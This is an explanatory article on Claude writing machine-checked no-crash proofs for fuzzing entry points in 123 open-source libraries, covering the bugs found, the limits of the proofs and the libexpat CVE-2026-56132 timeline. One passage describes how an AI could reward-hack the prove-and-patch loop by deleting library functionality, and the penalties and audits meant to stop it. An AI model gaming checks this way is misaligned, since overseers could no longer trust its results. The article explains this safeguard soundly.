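# Long-undetected bugs found while Claude formally verified 123 open-source libraries

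## What was verified, and why testing had left bugs behind

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every input the statement covers. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that Claude had written such proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are shared components that other software uses to compress files, parse data or decode images. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did the work with Theorem, a company that, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, combines formal verification with AI models trained to write and check proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude found "bugs that had eluded detection for years" along the way.

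Proofs about real software used to be rare because they took so much expert labour. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the project from the National University of Singapore, cites that figure to show how much less labour proofs now take; the Claude proofs took a few weeks. Few open-source maintainers could spend twenty person-years on a proof, so they test instead. The 123 libraries come from a programme of unusually heavy automated testing, so it is a little surprising that many bugs remained.

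### Fuzzing and the crash as a signal

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to do this continuously for open-source projects. According to the service's early description, *OSS-Fuzz*, a maintainer or an outside volunteer writes one or more small test programs, and Google's machines run them and automatically report any bugs they find. Each test program, called an entry point (or "fuzz target" or "fuzz harness"), receives a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to one part of the library, such as the function that parses a document.

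Most fuzzing uses no description of the correct output and detects bugs only when the program crashes. Many memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch at that moment, do not cause a crash. For example, a C program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer will often use whatever byte is there and continue. OSS-Fuzz therefore builds libraries with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to the program's memory accesses. It keeps a map of the bytes the program may currently use, leaves forbidden gaps around each block of memory, and halts the program with an error report when an access touches a forbidden byte. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does something similar for operations whose behavior the C language leaves undefined, such as overflow in signed arithmetic.

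AddressSanitizer can miss a read that overshoots far enough to land inside another live block of memory, and it misses faults that break no memory rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults of the second kind, which violate the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An entry point can catch some of them with an assertion, a line of code that halts the program if a stated condition is false. For a compression library, the entry point may compress the input, decompress the result and halt if the output differs from the original input. Fuzzing can find more than stray memory accesses. For example, an early report on the Google Testing Blog mentions an error in how OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, carried digits in its arithmetic.

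### The arithmetic of coverage

A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁵, or about 1.1 trillion, possible five-byte inputs. A trillion blind runs would not cover them all, and few useful files are that short. *Keel* (2026), a paper about a verified proof checker for the Linux kernel, reports four thirty-minute fuzzing campaigns, each with four workers. Together they ran about 64 million inputs, or some 2,200 per worker per second. At that speed, one worker would need almost sixteen years to run every five-byte input. The Claude proofs cover all inputs shorter than 64 MiB, and the number of such inputs has more than 161 million digits.

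Modern fuzzers do better than this calculation suggests because they record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new, and alter those to generate more. Suppose a file format begins with a fixed four-byte marker. Blind sampling would hit the marker about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches new code and the fuzzer keeps that input, so it needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in all. This is how fuzzers reach code deep inside complicated parsers that random bytes would almost never reach.

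Coverage records which code ran, but not most of the values its variables held at the time. For example, a line that adds two lengths runs the same way whether the sum is 40 or so large that it wraps round to a small number, and only the second case is a bug. Once a fuzzer has reached that line with harmless values, ordinary coverage feedback generally won't make it keep an input just because the sum is closer to the limit. Such a bug can therefore go undetected for years in code that fuzzers run millions of times a day.

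Input size also limits fuzzing. Fuzzers usually keep inputs below about 1 MB, because larger ones take longer to run and offer many more places to make a pointless change. They therefore rarely test inputs between 1 MB and 64 MiB, and some bugs appear only in that range, for instance when a counter has to grow very large before it goes wrong. Lim and colleagues mention that some of the hundreds of bugs found during the proofs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

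### From a test to a theorem

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what is to be proved about a program. Writing specifications has traditionally required experts, and most libraries have none. Anthropic and Theorem therefore used the entry points that maintainers give to fuzzers as specifications. A maintainer who provides one already expects the program not to fail, whatever bytes it receives. A fuzzer tests only a sample of inputs, so it can't establish this for all of them as a proof would.

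The pipeline described by Lim and colleagues compiles an entry point and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a processor instruction set, with the sanitizers switched on for C and C++ code. It combines the program with Theorem's formal description of how RISC-V processors and Linux processes behave to generate a statement that the program never crashes. No person writes any of the statement by hand. Claude then writes a proof of it in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step by fixed logical rules.

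Completing such a proof means discharging its proof obligations, the smaller statements that must be proved before Rocq accepts the whole. For example, a loop might copy *n* bytes out of a buffer of length *n*, using a counter *i* that starts at zero. No one can run the loop for every possible *n*, so the usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. Here, "*i* is between 0 and *n*" will do. The obligations are to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that the invariant, together with the loop's test that *i* is less than *n*, keeps each read inside the buffer. Proving all three shows that the loop is safe for every *n*, so a finite proof can cover a range of inputs that no amount of testing could.

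The property is that for every input under 64 MiB, the compiled program ends normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a detected memory error. To write this as a formula, let *P* be the compiled program, *x* the input and |*x*| its length in bytes. Let *E* be the set of circumstances the model allows (memory layouts and operating system responses), and let *e* be one of them. The symbol ∀ means "for every".

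∀*x* ∀*e*: (|*x*| < 2²⁶ and *e* ∈ *E*) ⟹ the run of *P* on *x* in *e* ends in a normal exit

The number 2²⁶ is 64 MiB in bytes, about 67 million (most accounts write "64 MB"). The teams could raise this parameter by regenerating the statement and proving it again. The formula also requires the program to end, so an endless loop would make it false. A fuzzer can only approximate this check with a time limit, and according to the Google Testing Blog, not every project treats a timeout as a bug.

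The word "detected" also limits what the theorem covers. The theorem is about a program with AddressSanitizer's checks built in, and it amounts to a proof that those checks never fire. It can still hold if the program makes an invalid memory access that the checks miss and that does no visible damage.

### The conditions attached to the proof

The formula holds inside a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the model's terms: one thread, a static binary, RISC-V, a fixed memory budget, and Linux behaviour as the model defines it. Because the model has only one thread, bugs that arise when two threads touch the same data are out of scope. A static binary carries all its library code in one file and loads nothing more when it starts. The theorem applies only to the amount of memory the model gives the process, and does not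 extend to a machine with a different amount.

The advantage of verifying machine code instead of C source is that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler, which may have bugs and mistranslate the source. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, makes this case for a separate project at the security firm Zellic. However, the proof covers only one binary. Leip points out that x86, the instruction set in most PCs and servers, is notably harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. A library installed on an x86 laptop comes from the same source as the verified RISC-V program, so a fault that the proof rules out is probably absent there too, but the x86 binary is a different program and nobody has proved anything about it.

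According to Lim and colleagues' analysis, the proofs still rest on a fairly small set of assumptions. The entry point and the theorem have to express what people care about, the models of the processor and of Linux have to match the real ones, and Rocq's checker and the machine it runs on have to be sound. Fuzzing is still useful after a proof because it "tests what the proof trusts", as the *Keel* paper puts it.

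Claude is not on that list. Kleppmann (2025) explained why in *Prediction*, some months before the project: a language model may produce nonsense, but a small proof checker will reject any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The proofs would be hard to check any other way because they are so long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title. OpenNET's Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes a single proof of about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The landmark 2005 Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Jason Gross, a co-founder of Theorem and one of the project's authors, told VentureBeat that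 he would not know how to review 60,000 lines of code.

These line counts measure labour and are a very poor guide to how strong a theorem is. Proofs about machine code have to account for every register and every byte of memory, and nobody had much reason to keep them short.

### Entry points and whole libraries

Claude proved the property for 239 entry points, about two per library, so calling all 123 libraries verified would overstate the result. Each proof covers the calls that its entry point makes. A function that no entry point calls, directly or through other functions, could crash on every input and all 239 theorems would still be true.

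Lim and colleagues tried to measure how much this leaves out. For 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public, they counted what share of the library's API (the functions it offers to other programs) appears in the entry point. The average was 22.1%, but the share varied widely. It was 100% for two libraries, 58% for the compression library zlib, 6.5% for cJSON, which reads and writes JSON data, and 0.7% for the web cache Varnish. The measure is rough because it counts functions by name, and a single call to a parser may run most of the code that handles untrusted data. cJSON's 6.5% may well cover much more than 6.5% of the risk. Still, for most of these libraries, the theorem doesn't cover most of the API.

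Even a function that the entry point calls may be safe only in the way the entry point uses it. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that lets a program read data in pieces. The read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it limits the request to the total size of the data. The two numbers are equal on the first read, but they differ on a later one, and the function can then run past the end of the buffer. The entry point opens the data, reads once and closes it, so the no-crash theorem is true and can be proved, yet an ordinary program that reads twice can still hit the bug. We can't tell from an invented example how often this happens in real libraries, but entry points written for fuzzers very often make one fixed sequence of calls, so there is no reason to think it is rare.

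Some of the 239 theorems are about code that differs from what the maintainers had published. When a bug made the no-crash statement false, Claude patched the library, the pipeline generated a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proved that one instead.

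## How failed proof attempts revealed bugs

Claude was trying to prove programs safe, and it found the bugs where it could not complete a proof. A proof attempt can fail because the statement is true but Claude has not yet found the argument, or because the statement is false and some input makes the program fail. Rocq rejects the incomplete proof in both cases, so the rejection doesn't show which one applies.

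### Prove, patch and prove again

According to Lim and colleagues, Claude changed the library's source code whenever it found a real bug. The pipeline then compiled the patched library and generated a new statement from the new binary, which Claude then tried to prove. The new statement is necessary because even a one-line patch can move thousands of instructions to new addresses, and a proof about the old binary doesn't directly apply to the new one.

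This arrangement gives an AI system an obvious way to cheat. A program that exits as soon as it starts never crashes, so Claude could have "fixed" a difficult library by deleting most of it. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on a measure without doing the work. The project therefore penalised patches, logged and audited all of them, and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects.

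Let *P* be the original program, *P′* the patched one and *B* a set of inputs. A theorem about which inputs a patch affects would have roughly this form:

∀*x*: *x* ∉ *B* ⟹ *P′* and *P* behave the same way on *x*

For a genuine fix, *B* can be limited to the inputs on which *P* failed and perhaps a few close to them, but it has to contain nearly every input if the patch removes the library's real functionality. An empty *B* would mean that the patch didn't change the program's behavior and shouldn't count as a bug fix. In that case, Claude had added a check the program didn't need, perhaps because it made a hard proof easier.

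The sequence ended only when Claude had a complete proof. A single remaining bug makes the no-crash statement false, so Claude could not finish an entry point until it had removed every failure the statement covers. If a patch introduced a new fault, the statement about the patched code would be false too.

### An invented example

The following made-up program is much simpler than anything in the project. It reads a file one byte at a time and keeps track of brackets. It has a table of 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15, and a counter *c* that starts at 0. The counter is an unsigned 32-bit number, so it can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295.

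- On an opening bracket, the program stops if *c* is 16. Otherwise it writes to slot *c* and then adds 1 to *c*.
- On a closing bracket, it subtracts 1 from *c* and then writes to slot *c*.
- It ignores every other byte.

We want to prove that every write lands inside the table. A natural invariant is "*c* is at most 16", which holds at the start. On an opening bracket, the program has just checked that *c* isn't 16, so *c* is at most 15. The write is therefore in range, and the new value of *c* is at most 16.

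On a closing bracket, the write is in range only if the new value of *c* is at most 15. Unsigned subtraction wraps round at zero, so the new value is

*c*_new = (*c* − 1) mod 2³²

Subtracting 1 from *c* gives a number between 0 and 15, as required, if *c* was between 1 and 16, but it gives 4,294,967,295 if *c* was 0. The proof therefore requires *c* to be at least 1 just before the subtraction, which the invariant doesn't guarantee.

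The next step is to look for a stronger invariant. Adding "*c* is at least 1" fails because *c* starts at 0. No other invariant will work either, because the program can reach the bad state, which makes the no-crash statement false. If the file begins with a closing bracket, subtracting 1 from 0 causes an integer underflow, and the program tries to write out of bounds, to slot 4,294,967,295 of a 16-slot table.

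The missing fact also helps us find the faulty line. A fuzzer's crash report would begin at the write, which in a large program may be far from the subtraction that caused it. In the proof, we worked backwards from the write to the condition it depends on and found a subtraction with no check before it. The opening branch checks for a full table, but the programmer forgot to check for an empty one in the closing branch. If we add "stop if *c* is 0" there, the proof goes through.

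Now suppose that an earlier part of the program has already rejected every file with unbalanced brackets. The original code is then correct, because *c* can never be 0 when a closing bracket arrives. But the proof still gets stuck at the subtraction, because the invariant "*c* is at most 16" doesn't imply that *c* is at least 1 there. This time the solution is a stronger invariant, which says that however far we read on from the current position, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones by at most *c*. If the next byte is a closing bracket, reading just that byte gives an excess of one, so *c* must be at least 1.

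The stuck proof obligation looks the same in the buggy and correct versions, and the only way to tell them apart is to find out whether any input leads to the bad state. A suspected bug is usually easy to confirm by running the code once on the right input. But no number of successful runs can prove that the correct version is correct, so Claude has to find the stronger invariant. Finding these invariants presumably took much of the labour.

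A bounds check can fail in a similar way. Lim and colleagues give a numerical example using their invented library, whose read function checks each request against the total size of the data instead of the number of bytes remaining. A safety proof needs the invariant that the reading position never passes the end of the data. In the example, the data is 64 bytes long and the function receives two requests for 40 bytes each. The first read leaves the position at 40. The second should shrink to 24 bytes, but the check compares 40 with 64 and allows the full read. The function reads 16 bytes too many and moves the position to 80, so the invariant breaks at the faulty check.

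### A decompressor that needed 20 MB

One bug that Anthropic reports closely resembles the bracket example. A counter in a decompressor underflows, and the program then writes outside its memory. The main difference is that the invented program fails on the first byte, while the decompressor fails only on a rare input of about 20 MB. Neither Lim and colleagues nor OpenNET identifies the library that contains this bug.

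Triggering the bug takes a 20 MB input, which is twenty times the usual fuzzing limit. A fuzzer with that limit would never try an input that large, however long it ran.

Raising the limit would help less than one might hope, because large inputs take longer to process. If the decompressor processed 100 MB a second with the sanitizers on, a fuzzing worker could run only five 20 MB inputs a second, compared with a couple of thousand small ones.

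Coverage feedback also does little to steer the fuzzer toward such a file, because a loop that runs ten million times executes the same lines as one that runs a thousand times. Common fuzzers do record how often each piece of code runs, but only in coarse bands. In AFL and libFuzzer, two of the most widely used, the top band starts at 128, so they don't distinguish between higher counts. Compressed data adds to the problem, because a random change to one byte often corrupts everything after it, and the decompressor stops with an error long before the end of the file.

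None of this affects a proof by invariant, which treats the tenth pass through a loop the same way as the ten-millionth. If what Claude has proved so far doesn't rule out a state in which the counter wraps, the proof obligation fails, and Claude then has to work out whether any input can lead to that state. The theorem's 64 MiB limit still matters, because a similar bug that needed 100 MB would leave the theorem true, and Claude could have finished the proof without noticing the bug.

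A rare bug can still be harmful, because an input that random testing almost never produces can be easy to make for an attacker who has read the code. People also routinely send each other compressed files of 20 MB. How serious the bug is depends on what is in the memory that the program overwrites and how much control an attacker has over the value it writes there.

### What "hundreds of bugs" covers

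Lim and colleagues and OpenNET both report hundreds of bugs without giving an exact figure. OpenNET adds that fuzzing had missed these bugs and that Claude prepared fixes for them. Both sources repeat the project's own account, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The figure is at least plausible. "Hundreds" reasonably means at least 200 bugs, and 200 would be about 1.6 per library, or a little under one per entry point. That isn't an extraordinary rate for old C and C++ code. The bugs may also be very unevenly spread, with dozens in a few neglected libraries and none in many others.

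How impressive the number of bugs is depends on what counts as a bug. Here, a bug is anything that makes the no-crash statement false, so the faults vary widely in severity. An out-of-bounds write may let an attacker take over a program, while a signed arithmetic overflow may have no visible effect in the version people install.

The statement also covers every response from the operating system that the model allows, which probably adds bugs that many maintainers would not worry about. Programs often request memory from the operating system, and programmers often forget to handle a failed request. In ordinary fuzzing these requests nearly always succeed, so the mistake stays hidden. If the model allows Linux to deny the request, the program crashes on an otherwise harmless input, and Claude has to patch it. Strictly speaking, this is a real bug, but it is a different kind of discovery from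 the one in the decompressor.

Some failed proofs may not be the library's fault, because the entry point, often written in a hurry, can contain mistakes too. Lim and colleagues note that a test program that calls functions in a forbidden order can crash and falsify the theorem "without implicating the library". Shared code can also distort the count of bugs. If two of the 123 libraries contain the same component, a fault in it could appear in two sets of proofs, and there would be more patches than distinct bugs.

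Anthropic's statement that the bugs had escaped detection for years may be true of only some of them. OSS-Fuzz has existed since 2016, so it can have missed a bug for ten years at most, and for less if the library joined later or the faulty line is newer. Dating a bug requires finding the change that introduced it. OpenNET singles out a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library, and that bug has its own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. But one such bug is a poor basis for guessing how severe the others are.

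Besides buffer overflows, OpenNET mentions logic errors. These can make a program give a wrong answer without crashing, so a proof about crashes wouldn't necessarily reveal them. The assertions in some entry points, such as the compress-and-decompress check, probably made that possible.

Another invented example is a compressor that replaces a run of identical bytes with the byte and the length of the run. It stores the length in a single byte, which can hold numbers up to 255. For a run of 256 zeros, the stored length wraps to 0, so the decompressor outputs nothing. Every memory access is legal, but the user has lost 256 bytes of data. If the entry point compares the result with the original, the assertion fails and the no-crash statement is false. A proof attempt would get stuck because it needs the run length to be at most 255, which again leads to the faulty line. If the entry point makes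 no comparison, the no-crash statement is true, and Claude can prove it without finding the bug.

The proofs can reveal only violations of rules that somebody wrote down, so a fuller specification would catch more bugs. OpenNET reports one proof against such a specification, in which Claude showed that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format, though few libraries have a document that precise.

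### Which libraries are named in public

There is no full public list of the libraries in which Claude found bugs. The libraries named so far fall into two very unequal groups.

| How public accounts name the library | Libraries |
|---|---|
| Reported to contain a bug | libexpat (OpenNET) |
| Named only as verified, with a public proof (Lim and colleagues) | Boost.Beast, Boost.JSON, bzip2, cgif, cJSON, coturn, double-conversion, fast_float, glaze, json-c, jsoncons, leptonica, libdiginet, libpcap, libreac, Mbed TLS, msgpack-c, omx-clap-core, OpenSSL, plugin-hostd, pupnp, reac-pw, reac-repacer, simdjson, skcms, speex, SPIRV-Tools, tinyobjloader, Varnish, yajl-ruby, zlib, zstd |
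| Named only as verified, in other reports | cpp-httplib, freerdp, libcups, libzmq |

In total, these accounts name 37 of the 123 libraries. The 29 whose size Lim and colleagues measured range from reac-repacer, with 290 lines of code, to leptonica, an image-processing library with almost 145,000. OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which provide cryptography to much other software, each offer more than 2,000 functions. The list also includes projects that most programmers won't have heard of, and at least one item, reac-pw, is an application rather than a library.

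Being named as verified doesn't show whether a library in the lower two rows originally had bugs, because the proof may concern a version that Claude had already patched. Several of these libraries decompress data, but none of these accounts links any of them to the 20 MB underflow.

Only 32 of the 123 libraries have public proofs, and the bugs may be part of the reason. Publishing a proof about a patched program beside the original source would show readers where the patch is, and therefore where the bug was, so it would be sensible to hold the proof back until users have the fix. This motive is a guess, though, and the volume of the proofs could be reason enough to release them in stages.

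### Errors in the description of x86

The proofs for the 123 libraries use a mathematical model of RISC-V processors, but the project also included work on a model of x86. According to Anthropic, this work exposed hundreds of errors in the x86 reference documentation and a few in the hardware.

A model of a processor is essentially a function that takes the state of the machine before an instruction and gives the state afterwards. The state consists of the contents of every register, every byte of memory, and the flags, which are single bits recording facts such as whether the last result was zero. Reference manuals describe the same thing in a mixture of prose, tables and pseudocode. A manual can omit a case or describe it differently in two places without most readers noticing, but someone writing a function has to give one definite answer for every case. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The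 proof is in the spec*, make the general point that formalising software forces people and AI models alike to reason explicitly about its behaviour and assumptions. Some errors therefore come to light before anyone attempts a proof, because two passages in the manual contradict each other.

Other bugs appear without any proof, when people compare the model with a real processor. For example, suppose a manual says that an instruction sets a flag to 0, and the model does the same. We start the model and the processor in the same state, run the instruction on both, and find that the processor left the flag unchanged. This mismatch shows that there is an error somewhere.

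*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes the same method applied to software. CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, has a reference manual that covers normal use but gives little detail on odd cases. AI agents copied its functions line by line into Lean, another proof assistant, and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The copies have to be exact about details that a C programmer can ignore most of the time. For instance, the Lean version of a short function that counts the numbers in a range has to use subtraction that wraps round, as C's does.

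A mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong. In another part of the Claude project, OpenNET reports, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, and the team compared it with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. With x86, the error could be in the model, the manual or the chip. If the model follows the manual faithfully and the chip does something else, the manual is more likely to be wrong, because chips are tested far more than manuals are. Concluding that the chip is wrong takes further evidence, such as a second processor that should behave identically but doesn't. So it makes sense that the project found hundreds of errors in documents and only a few in hardware.

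A failed proof attempt starts from a stated property and can reveal any input that violates it, however rare. Comparing a model with a processor requires no such property, only two descriptions that should agree, but it relies on sampling and can miss rare cases, as a fuzzer can. An error in a manual is unlikely to crash a program, but it can undermine proofs. If the x86 model had copied the mistake, Rocq could have accepted a valid proof about behavior that no real processor has.

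## The libexpat memory bug in the public record

Press coverage links only one numbered vulnerability to the Claude proofs, a memory-safety error in libexpat listed as CVE-2026-56132. The library reads XML, a text format that many programs use for documents, settings and messages. Pipping calls it one of the most widely used free XML parsers written in C in *Expat 2.8.2 released, fixes 13 vulnerabilities*. As a streaming parser, it passes each piece of a document to the calling program as it reads, without first loading the whole document into memory. NetBSD's copy of the manual lists Mozilla, Perl's XML::Parser and Python's xml.parsers.expat among the library's users, so many people run libexpat without having chosen to install it.

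### Who found the bug

OpenNET gives CVE-2026-56132 as an example of the buffer overflows that Claude found while constructing proofs. Its only link for the CVE is to Debian's tracker, which doesn't record who found the bug or how.

Earlier public records of the bug don't mention proofs either. Anthropic's record, *ANT-2026-X3EB6DN3 · libexpat/libexpat*, names the model Claude Mythos Preview as the discoverer and dates the finding to 20 March 2026, seven months before news of the proofs. Trail of Bits, a security firm, checked the finding and reported it to libexpat. Sebastian Pipping, who announces libexpat's releases, credits Anthropic, Matthew Fernandez and Alessandro Gario of Trail of Bits with reporting and fixing the bug. Pipping's *libexpat 2.8.2 fixes 14 vulnerabilities (integer overflow, out-of-bounds write, ..)* (2026) quotes the change log, which has one line on the bug and points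 to the fix, pull request 1272. The code in that fix doesn't mention a proof.

Anthropic doesn't state how Claude found the bug, but that omission is weak evidence because the record is a form with fields for the bug's type, location and severity and none for the method. The crash log doesn't settle how Claude found it either. It shows one of libexpat's own fuzzing entry points running once on a single prepared file with AddressSanitizer switched on. Anyone would confirm a suspected bug that way, whether they suspected it from reading the code or from getting stuck on a proof.

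Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard gives more detail. It lists the CVE under a general search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, in which Claude looks for bugs and outside firms check many of them. The list also includes bugs in OpenSSL and FreeRDP, two of the verified libraries, so Anthropic was searching some of the same code by means other than formal verification.

OpenNET was summarising Anthropic's announcement and technical paper, and may have taken the example from there. If so, Claude may have found the bug a second time while trying to prove something about an unpatched version, or the proof work may have been under way by March. Records from the time confirm neither possibility. The safest reading is that Claude found the bug during the general search and that the link to the proofs is unconfirmed. The bug is still a useful example of what can go undetected in a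 heavily fuzzed library, but it shouldn't count as evidence of what failed proofs reveal.

As far as anyone has reported, the other twelve vulnerabilities fixed in version 2.8.2 are unrelated to the project. Pipping credits them to other people, including himself.

### Two parsers and one array

According to the public advisory, as reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-56132* (2026), the bug is a buffer overflow in the heap, the region from which a program requests blocks of memory as it runs. libexpat can use more than one parser on a document, and these parsers can share a data structure. The structure uses an array that has to grow as the parser needs more slots. libexpat mishandled the resizing when parsers shared the structure, so it could write past the end of the array.

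The fix makes the cause fairly clear. Each parser kept its own note of the array's size, and the shared structure kept none. Let *N* be the number of slots the array really has, *n* the number a parser has noted, and *i* the slot it is about to write, counting from 0. In simplified form, the old code relied on this argument:

*i* < *n* and *n* ≤ *N* ⟹ *i* < *N*

The program checked the first condition but assumed the second. The second holds with a single parser, which updates its recorded size whenever it resizes the array. When two parsers share the array, one can resize it without updating the other's recorded size. If that size is now too large, the check can allow an out-of-bounds write. The fix stores the size with the array in the shared structure and checks *i* against that size.

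A proof attempt would have to establish *n* ≤ *N* at the write, and would get stuck there for the same reason as in the bracket example. The bug is also within the scope of the Claude proofs, whose model excludes interference between threads. Although the CVE record files it under "Incorrect Synchronization", which usually suggests such interference, the only mismatch is between the two recorded values of the size. The crash log shows the faulty write in the program's first thread, with no sign of a second.

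Anthropic's record seems to be slightly wrong about the cause. The array it describes holds single characters and belongs to one parser, but AddressSanitizer reported a four-byte write, which fits the shared array of integers that the fix changes. Claude had found a real memory error but apparently misidentified the array. That mistake would be harder to make when working from a stuck proof obligation, which concerns one particular write, so it is a small further reason to doubt that the March finding came from a proof attempt.

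### How long the bug went unnoticed

OSV's *CVE-2026-56132* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every libexpat version as affected, back to test releases from the 1990s. Whoever filed the CVE gave the affected range as version 0 up to 2.8.2, and the database filled in the versions between. People often enter 0 when they haven't looked for the change that introduced a bug, so the list isn't evidence that this one is more than 25 years old.

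Debian's *CVE-2026-56132* supports a lower minimum age for the bug. Debian marks its libexpat 2.5.0 package as vulnerable, and later issued a fixed package still based on 2.5.0. Its developers therefore had to adapt the fix to that older code, which suggests that the bug was there. Version 2.5.0 came out in October 2022, so the bug was probably at least three years and five months old when Claude found it, and it may be much older.

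We can show only that fuzzers could have found the bug during part of that time. The entry point in the crash log is xml_lpm_fuzzer, so it can reach the bug. The copyright lines of Brand and Pipping in *xml_lpm_fuzzer.cpp* are from 2022 and 2025. A change log in FreeBSD's *contrib/expat* shows that the file was part of libexpat by spring 2025, since version 2.7.1 corrected its omission from the 2.7.0 download. So for about a year, a published entry point could reach the bug and no one reported it. Before then, people may have been fuzzing libexpat without any entry point that could get two parsers into the necessary state.

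Google was fuzzing the library during at least some of this period. *Expat 2.7.5 released, includes security fixes* credits ClusterFuzz, the system that runs OSS-Fuzz's tests, with finding an endless loop. That is a different bug with its own 2026 CVE. The full change log that Dubbs reproduces in *expat-2.8.2* also mentions a build option for OSS-Fuzz. The paths in Anthropic's crash log follow the layout of OSS-Fuzz's build environment, so the service probably built xml_lpm_fuzzer. There is no public figure for how many hours that fuzzer ran.

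The entry point is also better than most at getting deep into a parser. "LPM" stands for libprotobuf-mutator, a tool that alters a structured description of the input, such as a tree of document parts, rather than raw bytes as an ordinary fuzzer does, so far fewer of its inputs fail at the first syntax check. However, the bug depends on how two sizes compare, which ordinary coverage feedback mostly ignores. Fuzzing's usual size limit can't explain the miss, because this bug, unlike the decompressor bug, doesn't need an enormous file.

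### From the fix to users' machines

A fix in libexpat protects users only once it reaches the copy on their machine. Most Linux users get the library from a distribution, which packages and tests the new version or adapts the fix to an older one. FreeBSD's *Multiple vulnerability found in Expat* (2026), Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-56132* (2026) and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-56132 expat* (2026) give dates for three suppliers.

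| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Anthropic logs the finding | Anthropic |
| 28 May | The report goes to libexpat | Anthropic |
| 19 June | The patch and the CVE become public | Anthropic, CIRCL |
| 25 June | libexpat 2.8.2 comes out with the fix | Pipping |
| 28 June | FreeBSD enters an advisory | FreeBSD |
| 6 and 8 July | Amazon Linux 2023 and Amazon Linux 2 get fixed packages | Amazon Linux |
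| 17 August | Anthropic publishes its record | Anthropic |
| 8 September | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 get fixes | Red Hat |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces the proofs | Anthropic |
| 23 October | OpenNET links the CVE to them | OpenNET |

Anthropic's record lists the maintainer as acknowledging the report on 21 May, a week before the report went out. Perhaps someone at Trail of Bits contacted the maintainer informally first, or one of the dates is wrong.

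The CVE entry linked to the fix from the day it was published, so anyone could study the fix for six days before a release included it. After the release, Amazon Linux took 11 to 13 days to ship it and Red Hat took 75. Debian moved its current stable release, Debian 13, to libexpat 2.8.2 and repaired the 2.5.0 package in Debian 12. The repaired package is in Debian 12's security archive, but the main archive still carries the vulnerable one, so a Debian 12 machine that doesn't take security updates keeps the bug.

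Some programs contain their own copy of libexpat, so updating the system's copy doesn't fix them. Amazon Linux, for example, had to issue a separate update for its Firefox package. On 21 September, three months after the release, Red Hat listed 85 product entries as fixed and 35 as still affected, according to figures that CIRCL collects. Each entry is a combination of product and package, so these figures don't measure how many machines were exposed.

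### What a score of 6.9 means

The CVE record rates the bug 6.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. MITRE, which issued the CVE number, chose the ratings behind the score, and the US National Vulnerability Database gives the same ones. They describe an attack that needs local access and is of high complexity, but needs no account on the machine and no action by a user. They rate the harm from a successful attack as high for confidentiality and integrity (an attacker reading or changing data) and low for availability (the program no longer working).

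Each rating has a fixed numerical weight. For a bug like this one, whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)) ≈ 5.45

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 1.44

The total is 6.89, which rounds up to 6.9. That is the highest score in the medium band, which starts at 4.0, and changing any one of three debatable ratings would make the bug "high".

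| Ratings | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.9 | Medium |
| Availability harm high instead of low | 7.4 | High |
| Network access instead of local | 7.7 | High |
| Low complexity instead of high | 8.0 | High |

The availability rating is hard to understand, since heap overflows most commonly crash the program. The "local" rating is also doubtful. An XML parser has no network connection of its own, but a server may use one to parse documents from strangers. In a notice about a later libexpat bug, Sebastian Pipping (2026) called MITRE's "local" rating mistaken and gave "network" instead. That correction doesn't necessarily apply to CVE-2026-56132, whose conditions are different, but it is a reason not to rely on the "local" label. Pipping also wrote in the release post that CVSS scores are "unreliable and not a metric to base decisions on".

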